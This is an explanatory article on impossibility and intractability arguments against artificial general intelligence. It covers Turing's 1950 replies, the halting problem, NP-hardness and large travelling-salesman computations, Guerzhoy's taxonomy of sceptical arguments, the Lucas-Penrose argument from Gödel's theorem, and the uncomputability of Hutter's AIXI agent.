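# Whether general machine intelligence is impossible or only difficult: intractability arguments and lists of obstacles

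## What "impossible", "intractable" and "obstacle" mean for general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine's ability to perform the range of cognitive tasks that people can, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem or learning a new job. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can build it. Some sceptics offer impossibility arguments, which conclude from theorems, mostly in logic and computer science, that no machine, or no machine of a certain kind, could have general intelligence. Others list obstacles, meaning abilities that present systems lack, and infer that AGI is far off or needs methods nobody has found yet.

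Both kinds of argument are older than the phrase "artificial intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with the imitation game, a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He then went through the reasons people gave for expecting machines to fail, and answered an early version of each kind of argument.

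The argument Turing called the mathematical objection starts from results in logic, including Gödel's incompleteness theorem and one of his own. Turing proved that for any machine that answers yes-or-no questions, there are some it will answer wrongly or never answer. His example was to give the machine a full description of a machine and ask whether the machine described will ever answer "Yes" to any question. For some descriptions, the machine being questioned cannot answer correctly. The objectors concluded that the human intellect has a power that machines lack.

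Turing accepted the theorem, which shows that every particular machine has such a limit, but he rejected the inference because people had only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has none. He added that people often answer questions wrongly too, and that someone who finds a question one machine gets wrong has beaten only that machine, since another may get it right.

The "arguments from various disabilities" are not based on a theorem. They claim that "you will never make a machine do X", and Turing's examples of X include having a sense of humour, learning from experience and enjoying strawberries and cream. He thought people were confident in these claims because they generalised from a bad sample. They had seen thousands of machines, each built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other, and concluded that machines are necessarily narrow. Turing suspected that many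 of the supposed disabilities came from small memories. He thought that criticising a machine for lacking diversity of behaviour was just a way of saying it had too little storage, and until shortly before he wrote, a store of even a thousand digits was rare.

Turing's reply to the mathematical objection is stronger than his reply to the claim that no machine will ever do X. He showed that the mathematical objection lacks a premise it needs, and this remains true whatever engineers build or fail to build. In his other reply, he showed only that the evidence for the claim was poor. That gives no reason to expect a machine that does X, so the question stays open until we see what future machines can do.

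### The halting problem

An algorithm is a finite mechanical procedure, a list of instructions that someone could carry out without insight. The logician Robert Soare defines a computable function as one that such a procedure can calculate. Proving that *no* procedure can do a certain job requires an exact model of a procedure, which Turing supplied in 1936. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and an unlimited tape divided into squares. At each step it reads the symbol in one square. Given that symbol and the current state, a fixed table determines what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Cook (2022) notes in *The P versus NP Problem* that computer scientists still accept this model as the proper one, although it is older than physical computers. With enough tape and time, a Turing machine can run any ordinary program, so no digital computer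 can do a job that no Turing machine can do.

The halting problem is such a job: given a program and an input, decide whether the program ever stops. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual proof, which takes a few lines. Suppose a procedure H always returns the right answer. Write a program q that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when p receives its own text as input. If H returns "yes", q goes into an endless loop; if H returns "no", q stops. So for every program p,

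q halts on p if and only if p does not halt on p.

If p is q itself, then q must stop on its own text exactly when it runs forever on that text. No program can do that, so H cannot exist.

Textbooks usually credit this proof to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu found that the paper doesn't contain it. The machines in that paper run forever by design. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Turing did prove other problems undecidable, including the printing problem (whether a given program will ever print a given symbol), which is equivalent to the halting problem. The imitation-game question of whether a described machine will ever answer "Yes" is the printing problem in everyday words.

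The proof of uncomputability rules out only a procedure that is right about every program. A procedure can still be right about most of the programs people write and return "don't know" for the rest, and software engineers use checking tools of this sort. A perfect procedure also exists for any finite collection of programs, since a table of the correct answers would do, even if nobody knew how to fill it in.

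### P, NP and reductions

Many computable problems take too long to solve in practice. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in a number of steps no greater than a fixed polynomial, such as n² or n³, where n is the length of the input. When n is 100, n³ is a million, while the exponential 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems where a "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, a completed sudoku grid proves that the puzzle has a solution, and it is quick to check even if it took a long time to fill in. Every problem in P is also in NP, and whether the two classes are the same is the P versus NP problem.

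Reductions let one compare the difficulty of problems without solving them. The blog post *happy anniversary to turings paper* (2011) defines A as reducible to B if an algorithm can solve A given a subroutine for B. For questions about speed, the reduction must also run in polynomial time. A reduction from A to B shows that B is at least as hard as A, so to prove a new problem hard, one reduces a known hard problem *to* it. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would therefore imply that P = NP. Karp, in *P Versus NP*, recalls that the technique he demonstrated in 1972 has since linked thousands of problems from science, engineering and commerce, so that either all of them have efficient algorithms or none does.

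The travelling salesman problem shows how a reduction works. Given n towns and the distance between each pair, the task is to find the shortest round trip through all of them. Karp had proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether someone can visit every town on a road map exactly once and return to the start using only the roads shown. This road problem becomes a travelling salesman problem if the distance between two towns is set to 1 when a road joins them and 2 when none does. A round trip of total length n then exists exactly when the road problem has a solution. So a fast method for the travelling salesman problem would also give a fast method for the road problem, and therefore for every problem in NP.

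The travelling salesman problem is intractable only if P differs from NP. Most computer scientists expect that it does, but nobody had proved it by late November 2026, according to RMF24's *AI i P kontra NP. Stawką bezpieczeństwo szyfrowania na świecie*. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP. It holds that 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem about satisfying logical formulas, needs exponential time. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI had checked the proof with the Lean proof-checking language. It also reports that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped to formulate the hypothesis, agreed to examine the proof with Ryan Williams but warned that their involvement did not certify it. Anthropic has also announced a refutation,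 according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*.

If the refutation stands, many published lower bounds will need revision, but P versus NP will remain open. A running time of 2^√n is subexponential but still comes to about 10³⁰ steps at n = 10,000. A month later both companies published proofs, again with Lean versions, that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that this does not by itself prove P ≠ NP, but quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson as feeling for the first time that a proof may not be far away.

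### An NP-hard problem with 85,900 cities

In the late 1980s, a chip-design task at Bell Laboratories produced a travelling salesman problem with 85,900 points. According to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*, it is the largest instance anyone has solved exactly. In *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*, Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009) give the length of the shortest tour as 142,382,641 units and explain how one can be sure that no tour is shorter.

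A heuristic program, which searches for good tours but can't guarantee the best one, had already found a tour of that length. The remaining work was to prove that no shorter tour exists. The team's program first solved an easier problem in which the salesman may use fractions of roads, such as half of one and half of another. The best fractional solution cannot be longer than the best real tour, so its length is a lower bound. The program then raised the bound by adding constraints that every real tour satisfies but the fractional solution violated. With 18,312 such constraints, the bound was fewer than 963 units below the length of the known tour. The program then split the problem into cases until the bound in each case exceeded 142,382,640. Since all the lengths are whole numbers, this proved that no tour could be shorter than 142,382,641. The computation used more than 136 years of processor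 time, and checking the finished certificate took about 569 hours.

All of this is consistent with the theorem, because NP-hardness concerns the hardest inputs of each size and how the time needed to solve them grows as the size increases without limit. Solving a single instance, however large, is not evidence for or against the theorem. The theorem also doesn't imply that one must try every tour, although newspapers regularly write as if it did. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes the *Washington Post*'s claim that a laptop would need a thousand years for 22 cities. The number of possible tours of the Korean bars is about 2 followed by 367,308 zeros, yet by 2025 the team had found a tour and proved it optimal.

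Size is not a good guide to difficulty. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* lists 250 years of processor time for a tour of 49,687 British pubs and 97 years for a tour of 57,912 Dutch monuments.

Often an approximate solution is good enough. For a tour of cities around the world, the University of Waterloo's *World TSP* lists a solution that is provably no more than 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible. But even loose approximation is NP-hard when the distances can be arbitrary. If the reduction from road maps set the distance between unconnected towns to 1,000n instead of 2, any tour within a factor of 1,000 of the optimum would reveal whether the road trip exists. Distances on a real map obey geometric constraints, which make good approximations easier to find.

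Typical cases can also be hard. Modern encryption depends on problems that cryptographers believe are hard for nearly every randomly chosen key. So someone who argues that general intelligence is intractable must show, in addition to NP-hardness, that the situations an intelligent agent meets are hard cases and that approximate answers to them aren't good enough.

### Computing a function and learning it

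Encryption also illustrates the difference between computing a function and learning it from examples, as a machine learning program does. A computer with the key can encrypt a message in a fraction of a second. If the cipher is secure, learning to encrypt new messages without the key is infeasible, even from a million messages paired with their encrypted versions.

Leslie Valiant founded computational learning theory in 1984. In outline, a learner receives examples from some source and must produce a program that does well on fresh examples from the same source. It can fail because the examples are too few to single out a good program, or because finding one among the candidates takes too much computation. Neither failure rules out getting a good program another way. Someone who knows a cipher's key can program the cipher directly, even if learning it from examples would take too much computation.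 A learner with the right inductive bias, meaning built-in assumptions about which patterns to prefer, may also need far fewer examples than one without it.

Limits on a single kind of machine are weaker still. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that single-layer perceptrons, an early type of neural network, cannot represent certain simple functions under any setting of their parameters. One example is "one or the other but not both", which any laptop can compute. Turing had already pointed out in 1950 that a digital computer with enough memory and speed can imitate any other machine that moves between discrete states, so a weakness in one design applies to machines in general only if these universal machines share it.

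### Guerzhoy's five types

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts sceptical arguments by the limitation they invoke. Guerzhoy asks whether autoregressive language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece, can generate language at a human level. This is a narrower question than whether AGI is possible, but the same categories fit arguments about other machines with little change.

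Guerzhoy's first type of argument holds that the task is uncomputable. Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem is of this type when applied directly to language models. The second type holds that the task is computable but intractable. Jerry Fodor argued that human-like thought requires solving the frame problem, which is intractable in general. This is roughly the problem of working out what an action leaves unchanged. Guerzhoy also separates definite claims from "may be" claims, and he counts Fodor's among the latter because nobody claims that people always solve the frame problem exactly.

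The third type of claim is unlearnability, meaning that a suitable program exists and would run fast enough, but the models cannot find it from a feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy's example is Yann LeCun's argument that human-level language needs a world model, an internal model of how things behave, and that language models have none. The fourth type is that the architecture lacks representational capacity, so no setting of its parameters would work. Guerzhoy reads the phrase "stochastic parrots" this way, as a comparison with n-gram models, which choose each word from a fixed number of preceding words and so cannot add two arbitrarily long numbers. The fifth type is the category error. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that training on the form of language alone cannot, even in principle, lead to a grasp of meaning. Theorems about computation don't address this objection, which is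 that computing over text is the wrong kind of process.

Some arguments are hard to classify. In 2023, Noam Chomsky and his co-authors wrote that true intelligence is capable of moral thinking. They may have meant that no language model could produce the outputs of a moral thinker, which would be a claim of one of the first four types, or that producing such outputs is not moral thinking. Guerzhoy settles on the second reading, the category error, as the charitable one.

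Guerzhoy's main finding is that surprisingly many sceptical arguments are about learnability, even when they sound like something stronger. This follows partly from how he reads them. When a sceptic says that language models lack some mechanism, he by default takes it as a claim about learning, on the grounds that large enough neural networks can represent a very wide range of functions. A reader who doubts that this holds for a fixed network and inputs of any length would move some of the arguments back to the fourth type. Still, a good deal of the disagreement is about whether a given model can learn a given ability from the available data. That is largely an empirical question, and there are few proofs about it. The best-known attempt is a 2024 paper by Iris van Rooij and colleagues. According to Guerzhoy's reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning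 is Impossible* (2024), their proof has a gap because it concerns arbitrary sources of data and not human behaviour in particular.

Guerzhoy also argues that intractability is hard to reconcile with the view that people are purely physical. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable, he argues, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here, and he would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP. A third possibility is that the problem is intractable in the worst case but the instance that arose in nature was manageable. That possibility applies to engineering as much as to evolution, however, so it does little to support the sceptic's case.

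### Why the definition matters

Theorems about computation apply to exactly specified tasks, but the term "general intelligence" doesn't specify one. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure scores an agent by its success across all computable environments, and the agent with the highest score is provably uncomputable. A definition based on what a well-educated adult can do doesn't imply uncomputability, because well-educated adults don't solve the halting problem.

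Turing predicted that within about fifty years a machine would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes of questions. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in five minutes, so a table with a good reply for every possible point in each of them would pass this modest test. Uncomputability therefore cannot be the obstacle. But such a table could not be built, because for exchanges of 200 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 it would need about 10⁸⁰⁰ entries. The remaining questions are whether a program of reasonable size can do the same job in reasonable time, and whether anyone, or any training process, can find it.

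A sceptic can always set a stricter test, such as answering every question of some kind correctly, however long the question. The theorems then apply again, but people fail that test too. An impossibility argument about machines alone must show that a theorem rules out a task for machines and that people can do that same task.

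## The argument from Gödel's theorem

The best-known impossibility argument starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from it that human mathematical insight does something no computer program can do. Turing had rejected an early version because nobody had shown that the limits on machines don't also apply to people, and Lucas and Penrose tried to show that they don't.

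### The theorem and its unprovable sentence

A formal system consists of an exact language, axioms and rules of inference, with an algorithm that can check whether any series of formulas is a proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Gödel needed a slightly stronger property, ω-consistency: the system never proves that some number has a property while also proving separately, for 0, 1, 2 and so on, that each lacks it. The first incompleteness theorem, as Benacerraf states it in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (2003, first published in 1967), is that any ω-consistent formal system that includes ordinary addition and multiplication is incomplete, meaning that it can neither prove nor disprove some sentence in its language. J. Barkley Rosser later showed, with a different sentence, that plain consistency is enough.

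Gödel's proof constructs such a sentence. He gave a number to every formula and every sequence of formulas, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Checking a proof is mechanical, and arithmetic can express any mechanical check. The language therefore contains a formula B(x, y), which means "x is the number of a proof of the formula numbered y".

The next step is to make a sentence refer to its own number. Let D(x) be the formula "nothing proves the formula that results from putting the number x into formula number x". D has a number too, say d. Putting d into D gives a sentence H, which means that nothing proves the result of putting d into formula number d. That result is H itself. Writing g(H) for the number of H,

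H is true if and only if, for every x, B(x, g(H)) is false.

If the system proved H, the proof would have a number. The system could verify mechanically that this number belongs to a proof of H, so it would also prove that H is false. A consistent system therefore doesn't prove H, which makes H true. If the system disproved H, it would prove that some number belongs to a proof of H while also proving of each individual number that it doesn't, which an ω-consistent system never does.

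For a system F, this sentence is the Gödel sentence, G(F). The reasoning that leads to it is elementary enough to be carried out in F, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F could also prove that it is consistent, it would prove G(F), which no consistent F does. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is the second incompleteness theorem.

### The argument in five steps

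Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded from the first theorem that "minds cannot be explained as machines". Penrose defended related arguments in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). What they share is roughly this:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my mathematical methods, so that F proves exactly what I can establish.
2. I can see that F is consistent.
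3. So I can see that G(F) is true.
4. F, being consistent, cannot prove G(F).
5. So F did not capture all my methods after all.

F could be any formal system, so no formal system captures my methods. No computer does either, because Benacerraf accepts that every theorem-proving Turing machine has a formal system whose theorems are exactly the ones the machine prints.

If G(F) is added to F as a new axiom, the enlarged system has a Gödel sentence of its own. A program can keep adding Gödel sentences for ever, but a finite rule generates the whole infinite list, so even the system with all of them added has a further Gödel sentence. Lucas thought that a mind could always go one step further than the machine. This is unclear, because going beyond an infinite list means keeping track of the stages with transfinite ordinals, which extend counting past the infinite. Chalmers (1995) suggests in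 *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that the next step may at some point be too complex for a person as well.

### Machines that make mistakes

The logician Hartley Rogers proposed a machine that, unlike a formal system, could revise its conclusions as people do. It would adopt unproved statements provisionally and drop them if they led to a contradiction. Lucas replied that such a machine must work either at random, in which case it won't look intelligent, or by definite rules, in which case Gödel's method applies to those rules.

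That reply does not cover every machine that can retract its assertions. A program could run all possible programs, a little of each in turn, asserting that each one will never halt and withdrawing the assertion if that one halts. It would eventually settle on the right answer for every program, even though the halting problem is uncomputable. G(F) is equivalent to the claim that a search for a contradiction in F never halts, so the program would also settle on the truth about G(F) for every F. However, it would assert many falsehoods along the way, and it generally could not determine which of its current assertions would last.

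So Gödel's theorem limits machines that never retract an assertion. Turing made this point in a 1947 lecture, saying that a machine that people expect to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. Mathematicians are not infallible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* cites Drew McDermott's example of Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which appeared in 1879 and was accepted until Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890.

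Penrose (1996), answering his critics, accepts all this but says that mathematicians can correct such errors. His argument concerns an ideal, namely what mathematical insight can establish in principle. He grants that it may seem "not unreasonable" that actual mathematicians are computational while the ideal they strive for is not, but he finds it hard to see how computational beings could come close to such an ideal. The program that retracts its assertions, however, comes ever closer to a set of truths that no program can list, so approaching a non-computational ideal does not show that thought is non-computational.

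Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. In standard logic an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its Gödel sentence, so the argument does not apply to it. Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are mistakes rather than policies, because people withdraw a contradiction when they notice one and will not assert just anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two possible replies to Lucas. The contradiction might be too deeply hidden for anyone to use, or people might reason by a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything.

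Penrose warns that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, all of science would collapse. I think the damage would be smaller, because when naive set theory turned out to be inconsistent, mathematicians replaced it and kept most of the mathematics they had.

### Seeing that F is consistent

Even if human reasoning is sound underneath its lapses, as Chalmers is willing to grant, the argument still needs the claim that I can see that F is consistent, which most critics attack. Gödel's theorem shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To go beyond F and conclude that G(F) is true, I have to know that F is consistent.

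People have good grounds for believing that some systems are consistent. Gerhard Gentzen, for example, proved the consistency of elementary arithmetic by using methods from outside it. But if F captures all my methods, I have none outside F with which to prove its consistency. Inspecting the axioms does not always show whether a system is consistent, either. Suppose we add to ordinary arithmetic a rule that lets one write down 0 = 1 on finding an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. The resulting system is consistent only if Goldbach's conjecture, that there is no such number, is true, so anyone who could simply see that the system is consistent could see that the conjecture is true.

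Benacerraf concluded that I may well be a Turing machine without being able to find out which one. In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose tried to answer this by treating F as a list of axioms and rules. He argued that if F captures my reasoning, I can see that its axioms are true, and I would hardly rely on rules I found dubious, so I can see that F is sound. Chalmers objects that F might be a simulation of an entire brain. Any such program has an equivalent set of axioms and rules, but a single rule could be about as complicated as the brain, and nobody could check it by inspection.

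Penrose replies that even if the finished program is unfathomable, engineers can know the procedure that produced it, such as training a neural network. He argues that a robot could use this procedure to work out F, the formal system that describes its own mathematical beliefs. This may well give the robot a description of F, but it doesn't yet give it a reason to believe that F is consistent, since people can know exactly how they trained a network and still have no proof that its outputs never contradict each other.

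*Satan stultified* (Lucas, 2003), a reply to Benacerraf first published in 1968, instead presents the argument as a dialogue in which Lucas's opponent supplies the missing premise, that F is consistent. Someone who claims that F is equivalent to Lucas must admit this, because an inconsistent system would not be a plausible model of him. Once the opponent admits it, Lucas can assert G(F), which F cannot prove.

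But Lucas has then received information that F has not. Chalmers points out, in discussing Penrose, that F could also be given the information that it is consistent, and could then infer G(F). Gödel's theorem only prevents F from deriving G(F) without that outside help. If the extra information makes F a different machine, it also makes Lucas a different thinker.

Lucas also says it is empty to call him a machine without saying which one. He adds that the claim that he is some unspecified machine is ω-inconsistent, because he can show, for each particular machine, that he is not that one. But he can show this only for machines that he knows to be consistent, which is the point in dispute. The claim isn't empty either, because a neuroscientist could have good evidence that brains work by computation long before anyone could write out the program.

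### Beating one machine at a time

Turing pointed out that a person beats only one machine at a time. Lucas answers that he is asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. If for every machine there is some truth that he can establish and the machine can't, then he is not any of those machines, however trivial the truths are.

That inference is valid if we grant Lucas's premise about consistency. But it doesn't identify a truth that no machine can prove, because a machine with G(F) among its axioms can prove G(F) in one line. Turing's objection therefore still holds for anyone who wants to build a capable machine rather than reproduce Lucas's mind.

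C. H. Whiteley pointed out in 1962 that people have the same kind of limitation as machines. His example, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts it. Everyone else can assert it consistently, but nobody concludes from this that they have a different kind of mind with powers Lucas's lacks.

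### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* contains another version, which Chalmers thinks most commentators missed. It doesn't require anyone to inspect F and see that it is sound. I suppose that I am F. I know that I am sound, so F is sound, and so is the stronger system F′, which is F with the extra statement "I am F". I can therefore see that G(F′) is true. But if I am F, my powers are just those of F′, and F′ cannot prove G(F′). This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

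Chalmers traces the contradiction to a different premise, that I know I am sound. Suppose someone is certain that her beliefs contain no contradiction, and that she knows basic arithmetic, draws simple inferences, and knows what she believes. Gödel's construction yields a sentence S that is true if and only if she does not believe S. If she believed S, she would believe that she believes it. She would also believe that she doesn't, because S is equivalent to that. Her beliefs would then be contradictory, and she is certain that they aren't, so she concludes that she does not believe S. But this conclusion is equivalent to S, so she now believes S and has contradicted herself. The derivation does not assume that she is a computer. Chalmers infers that we may be sound but cannot know it beyond all doubt.

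Penrose replies that the paradox disappears if the beliefs are only about whether particular computations ever halt, which excludes S. He imagines an oracle, a device that no computer could imitate, which reports that a computation never halts if and only if that is true. Such an oracle could treat its own reports as reliable without contradiction.

This answers the charge that self-trust is always paradoxical, but it doesn't show that people have the kind of self-trust the argument needs. If I am a program, then "this program never contradicts itself" is a claim about whether a computation halts, and by the second incompleteness theorem I cannot prove it by my own methods unless I am inconsistent. A defender of AI can therefore deny that people know for certain that they are sound. Krajewski (2020) rejects both Lucas's and Penrose's arguments but accepts that Gödel's theorems imply that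 we cannot prove our own consistency.

Penrose notes that none of his commentators disputed his more cautious conclusion, that mathematicians do not find truths by an algorithm they can know to be sound. Chalmers accepts this conclusion and does not think it threatens AI.

### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel himself drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are absolutely unsolvable Diophantine problems. Diophantine problems concern whole-number solutions to polynomial equations, and one is absolutely unsolvable if the human mind could never find a proof that settles it.

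The reasoning assumes much less than Lucas's. Suppose that human mathematics, idealised with unlimited time and memory, is sound. If no machine produces exactly the theorems that people could prove, the mind surpasses every machine. If some machine F does, then G(F) is true but people can neither prove nor disprove it. Logicians can translate G(F) into a Diophantine problem. Nobody has to know which machine F is or see that it is consistent. Both halves of the disjunction could be true.

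According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas thinks Gödel clearly believed that there are no absolutely unsolvable problems, and therefore that minds surpass machines. But the belief that there are no such problems was a separate conviction about mathematics, which Gödel's theorem doesn't prove. Gödel could not rule out a theorem-proving machine that matched human insight, which people might even discover by experience without being able to prove it sound.

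Penrose finds such a machine far-fetched, though not illogical. He doubts that natural selection would have produced it, because our remote ancestors had no use for the advanced set theory it would have to master. He thinks it more likely that they evolved a general, non-computational capacity for understanding. But a general capacity that evolved for other purposes and later turned out to work on set theory could just as well be computational, so the evolutionary argument doesn't favour either kind.

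### What the argument would rule out

Lucas and Penrose set a much higher standard than engineers usually mean by AGI. They ask whether a machine could match everything that human mathematical insight could establish with unlimited time. Any actual person produces a finite output in a lifetime, and David Boyer objected in 1983 that a machine could simulate all of it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas replied that what a person could do matters, not only what the person ends up doing. That is a fair defence of his thesis about minds, but it makes the thesis even harder to check by testing a machine.

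Lucas concedes more in his original paper, where he expects machines to reproduce any particular piece of intelligent behaviour and to outdo people in nearly all respects. He calls the question they cannot answer "niggling, even trivial". He also allows that a sufficiently complex construction of valves and relays might come to have a mind of its own, though he would no longer call it a machine.

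Penrose goes further and argues that no computer can fully simulate a human brain. He infers that physics must contain some process that no computer can simulate, and he tentatively places it in microtubules, which are tiny structures inside cells. He acknowledges that the physical theory this requires has not been discovered yet. Even if he is right, someone might build a device that uses the same physics. Guerzhoy notes that people who use the argument against language models often mean that human thought is a different kind of process from anything a Turing machine does, which is a category-error claim.

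Penrose made one prediction about ordinary behaviour. In 1996 he wrote that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could manage the "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue" of the fictional conversation in *Shadows of the Mind* between a robot mathematician and its maker. Chatbots can now produce such dialogue, but this doesn't refute his argument, because the prediction never followed from the theorem. Gödel's theorem shows only that a consistent formal system F cannot prove sentences such as G(F). No job or conversation requires people to prove the corresponding sentence about their own brains, and nobody has shown that they could.

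## The ideal general agent that no computer can run

Lucas and Penrose measured machines against human mathematical insight, which nobody has defined exactly. Another route to uncomputability starts from an exact definition of general intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in as many kinds of environment as possible. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter worked out what the best possible agent by this definition would do. He named the agent AIXI, and no computer can run it.

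Hutter offered AIXI as a mathematical definition of the whole problem of AI, not as an argument against AI. With unlimited computing power, a program could play perfect chess by examining every possible game. But as Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, unlimited power would not by itself produce a program that drives a car, because nobody had defined that problem exactly.

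### The shortest program that prints a string

AIXI needs a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

Here U is a fixed universal Turing machine, which can run any program. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Most strings have no short description because there are too few short programs to describe them all. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Choosing a different universal machine changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two machines.

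No algorithm computes K. If one did, a program could use it to search for the first string whose complexity exceeds some huge number N, and print that string. Writing down N takes far fewer than N bits, so for a large enough N the whole program would be shorter than N bits. It would then print a string that no program that short can print. One can still approach K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel and noting the shortest that has printed x so far. But a shorter one may still be running, and nobody can tell in general whether it will finish.

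### Predicting with every program at once

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff used program length to decide how much to believe each explanation of some data. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, note that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four terms, and it gives 58 as the fifth. People prefer 10 because they apply Occam's razor, the rule that one should favour the simplest explanation that fits. Solomonoff's prior turns the rule into a probability:

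M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

|p| is the length of p, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. M(x) is also the chance that U prints something beginning with x when coin flips supply its program. To predict the next symbol, one compares M for each possible continuation. Programs that contradict the data drop out, and the rest vote according to their weights.

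This method, Solomonoff induction, works well for any source whose probabilities are computable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, cite the guarantee that if a predictor knowing the true probabilities would make E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus a term of order √E.

### From prediction to action

An agent also has to act, and its actions affect what it sees next. In Hutter's framework the agent and its environment take turns. At step t the agent chooses an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward rₜ. AIXI replaces Solomonoff's programs with environments and mixes them all together:

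ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ w(ν) · ν(percepts | actions), summed over all computable environments ν

The weight w(ν) is roughly 2^(−K(ν)), so simple environments count for more. If the agent's lifetime is m steps, AIXI picks the action aₜ that maximises

Σ over eₜ, max over aₜ₊₁, Σ over eₜ₊₁, …, max over aₘ, Σ over eₘ, of (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

The sums average over what the environment might do, and the maxima represent the agent choosing well at every later step. Because the formula adds up reward over the agent's whole lifetime, AIXI will accept a loss now for a larger gain later.

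A game described by Legg and Hutter illustrates how the agent learns. Someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and the player wins by guessing the number of heads. Suppose for simplicity that the coins are either both fair or both double-headed, and that the program for double-headed coins is three bits longer. The agent therefore starts with odds of 8 to 1 that the coins are fair, and it guesses one head, which wins with probability 4/9. Then both coins land heads. This is four times as likely with double-headed coins, so the odds fall to 2 to 1. The agent switches its guess to two heads, which now wins with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2, against 1/3 for one head. AIXI updates its odds and chooses its actions in the same way, but it considers every computable environment instead of just two.

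### A score for every agent

Legg and Hutter turned this framework into a measure of intelligence. They define intelligence informally as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and formally as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing actions, including a person at a keyboard. E is the set of computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, and it supplies the "wide range". V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, and so measures success. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) makes simple environments count for more and keeps the infinite sum finite.

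Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because it can do nothing else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, since many environments have regularities it can exploit. AIXI has the highest score by construction. Legg and Hutter do not know how well a person would score. They suggest that a person might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because the brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

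The weighting is disputable. Legg and Hutter concede that choosing a different universal machine can change which of two agents scores higher. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance across environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A designer who cares about hospitals and law courts has no obvious reason to weight environments by the length of the programs that generate them.

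### Why AIXI is uncomputable

AIXI's weights depend on K, which suggests that no program can run it. Leike and Hutter give a proof that does not rely on K. If a program could compute AIXI's choices, someone could write an environment that runs that program alongside the agent. The environment gives no reward as long as the agent does exactly what AIXI would do. After the agent first does something else, the environment gives a reward of 1 at every step.

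This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight w in AIXI's mixture. If AIXI is placed in it, AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own behaviour, so the reward it expects from continuing that behaviour falls towards zero and eventually below w. But AIXI also calculates that departing from that behaviour is worth at least w. AIXI must therefore do something other than what AIXI does, which is a contradiction.

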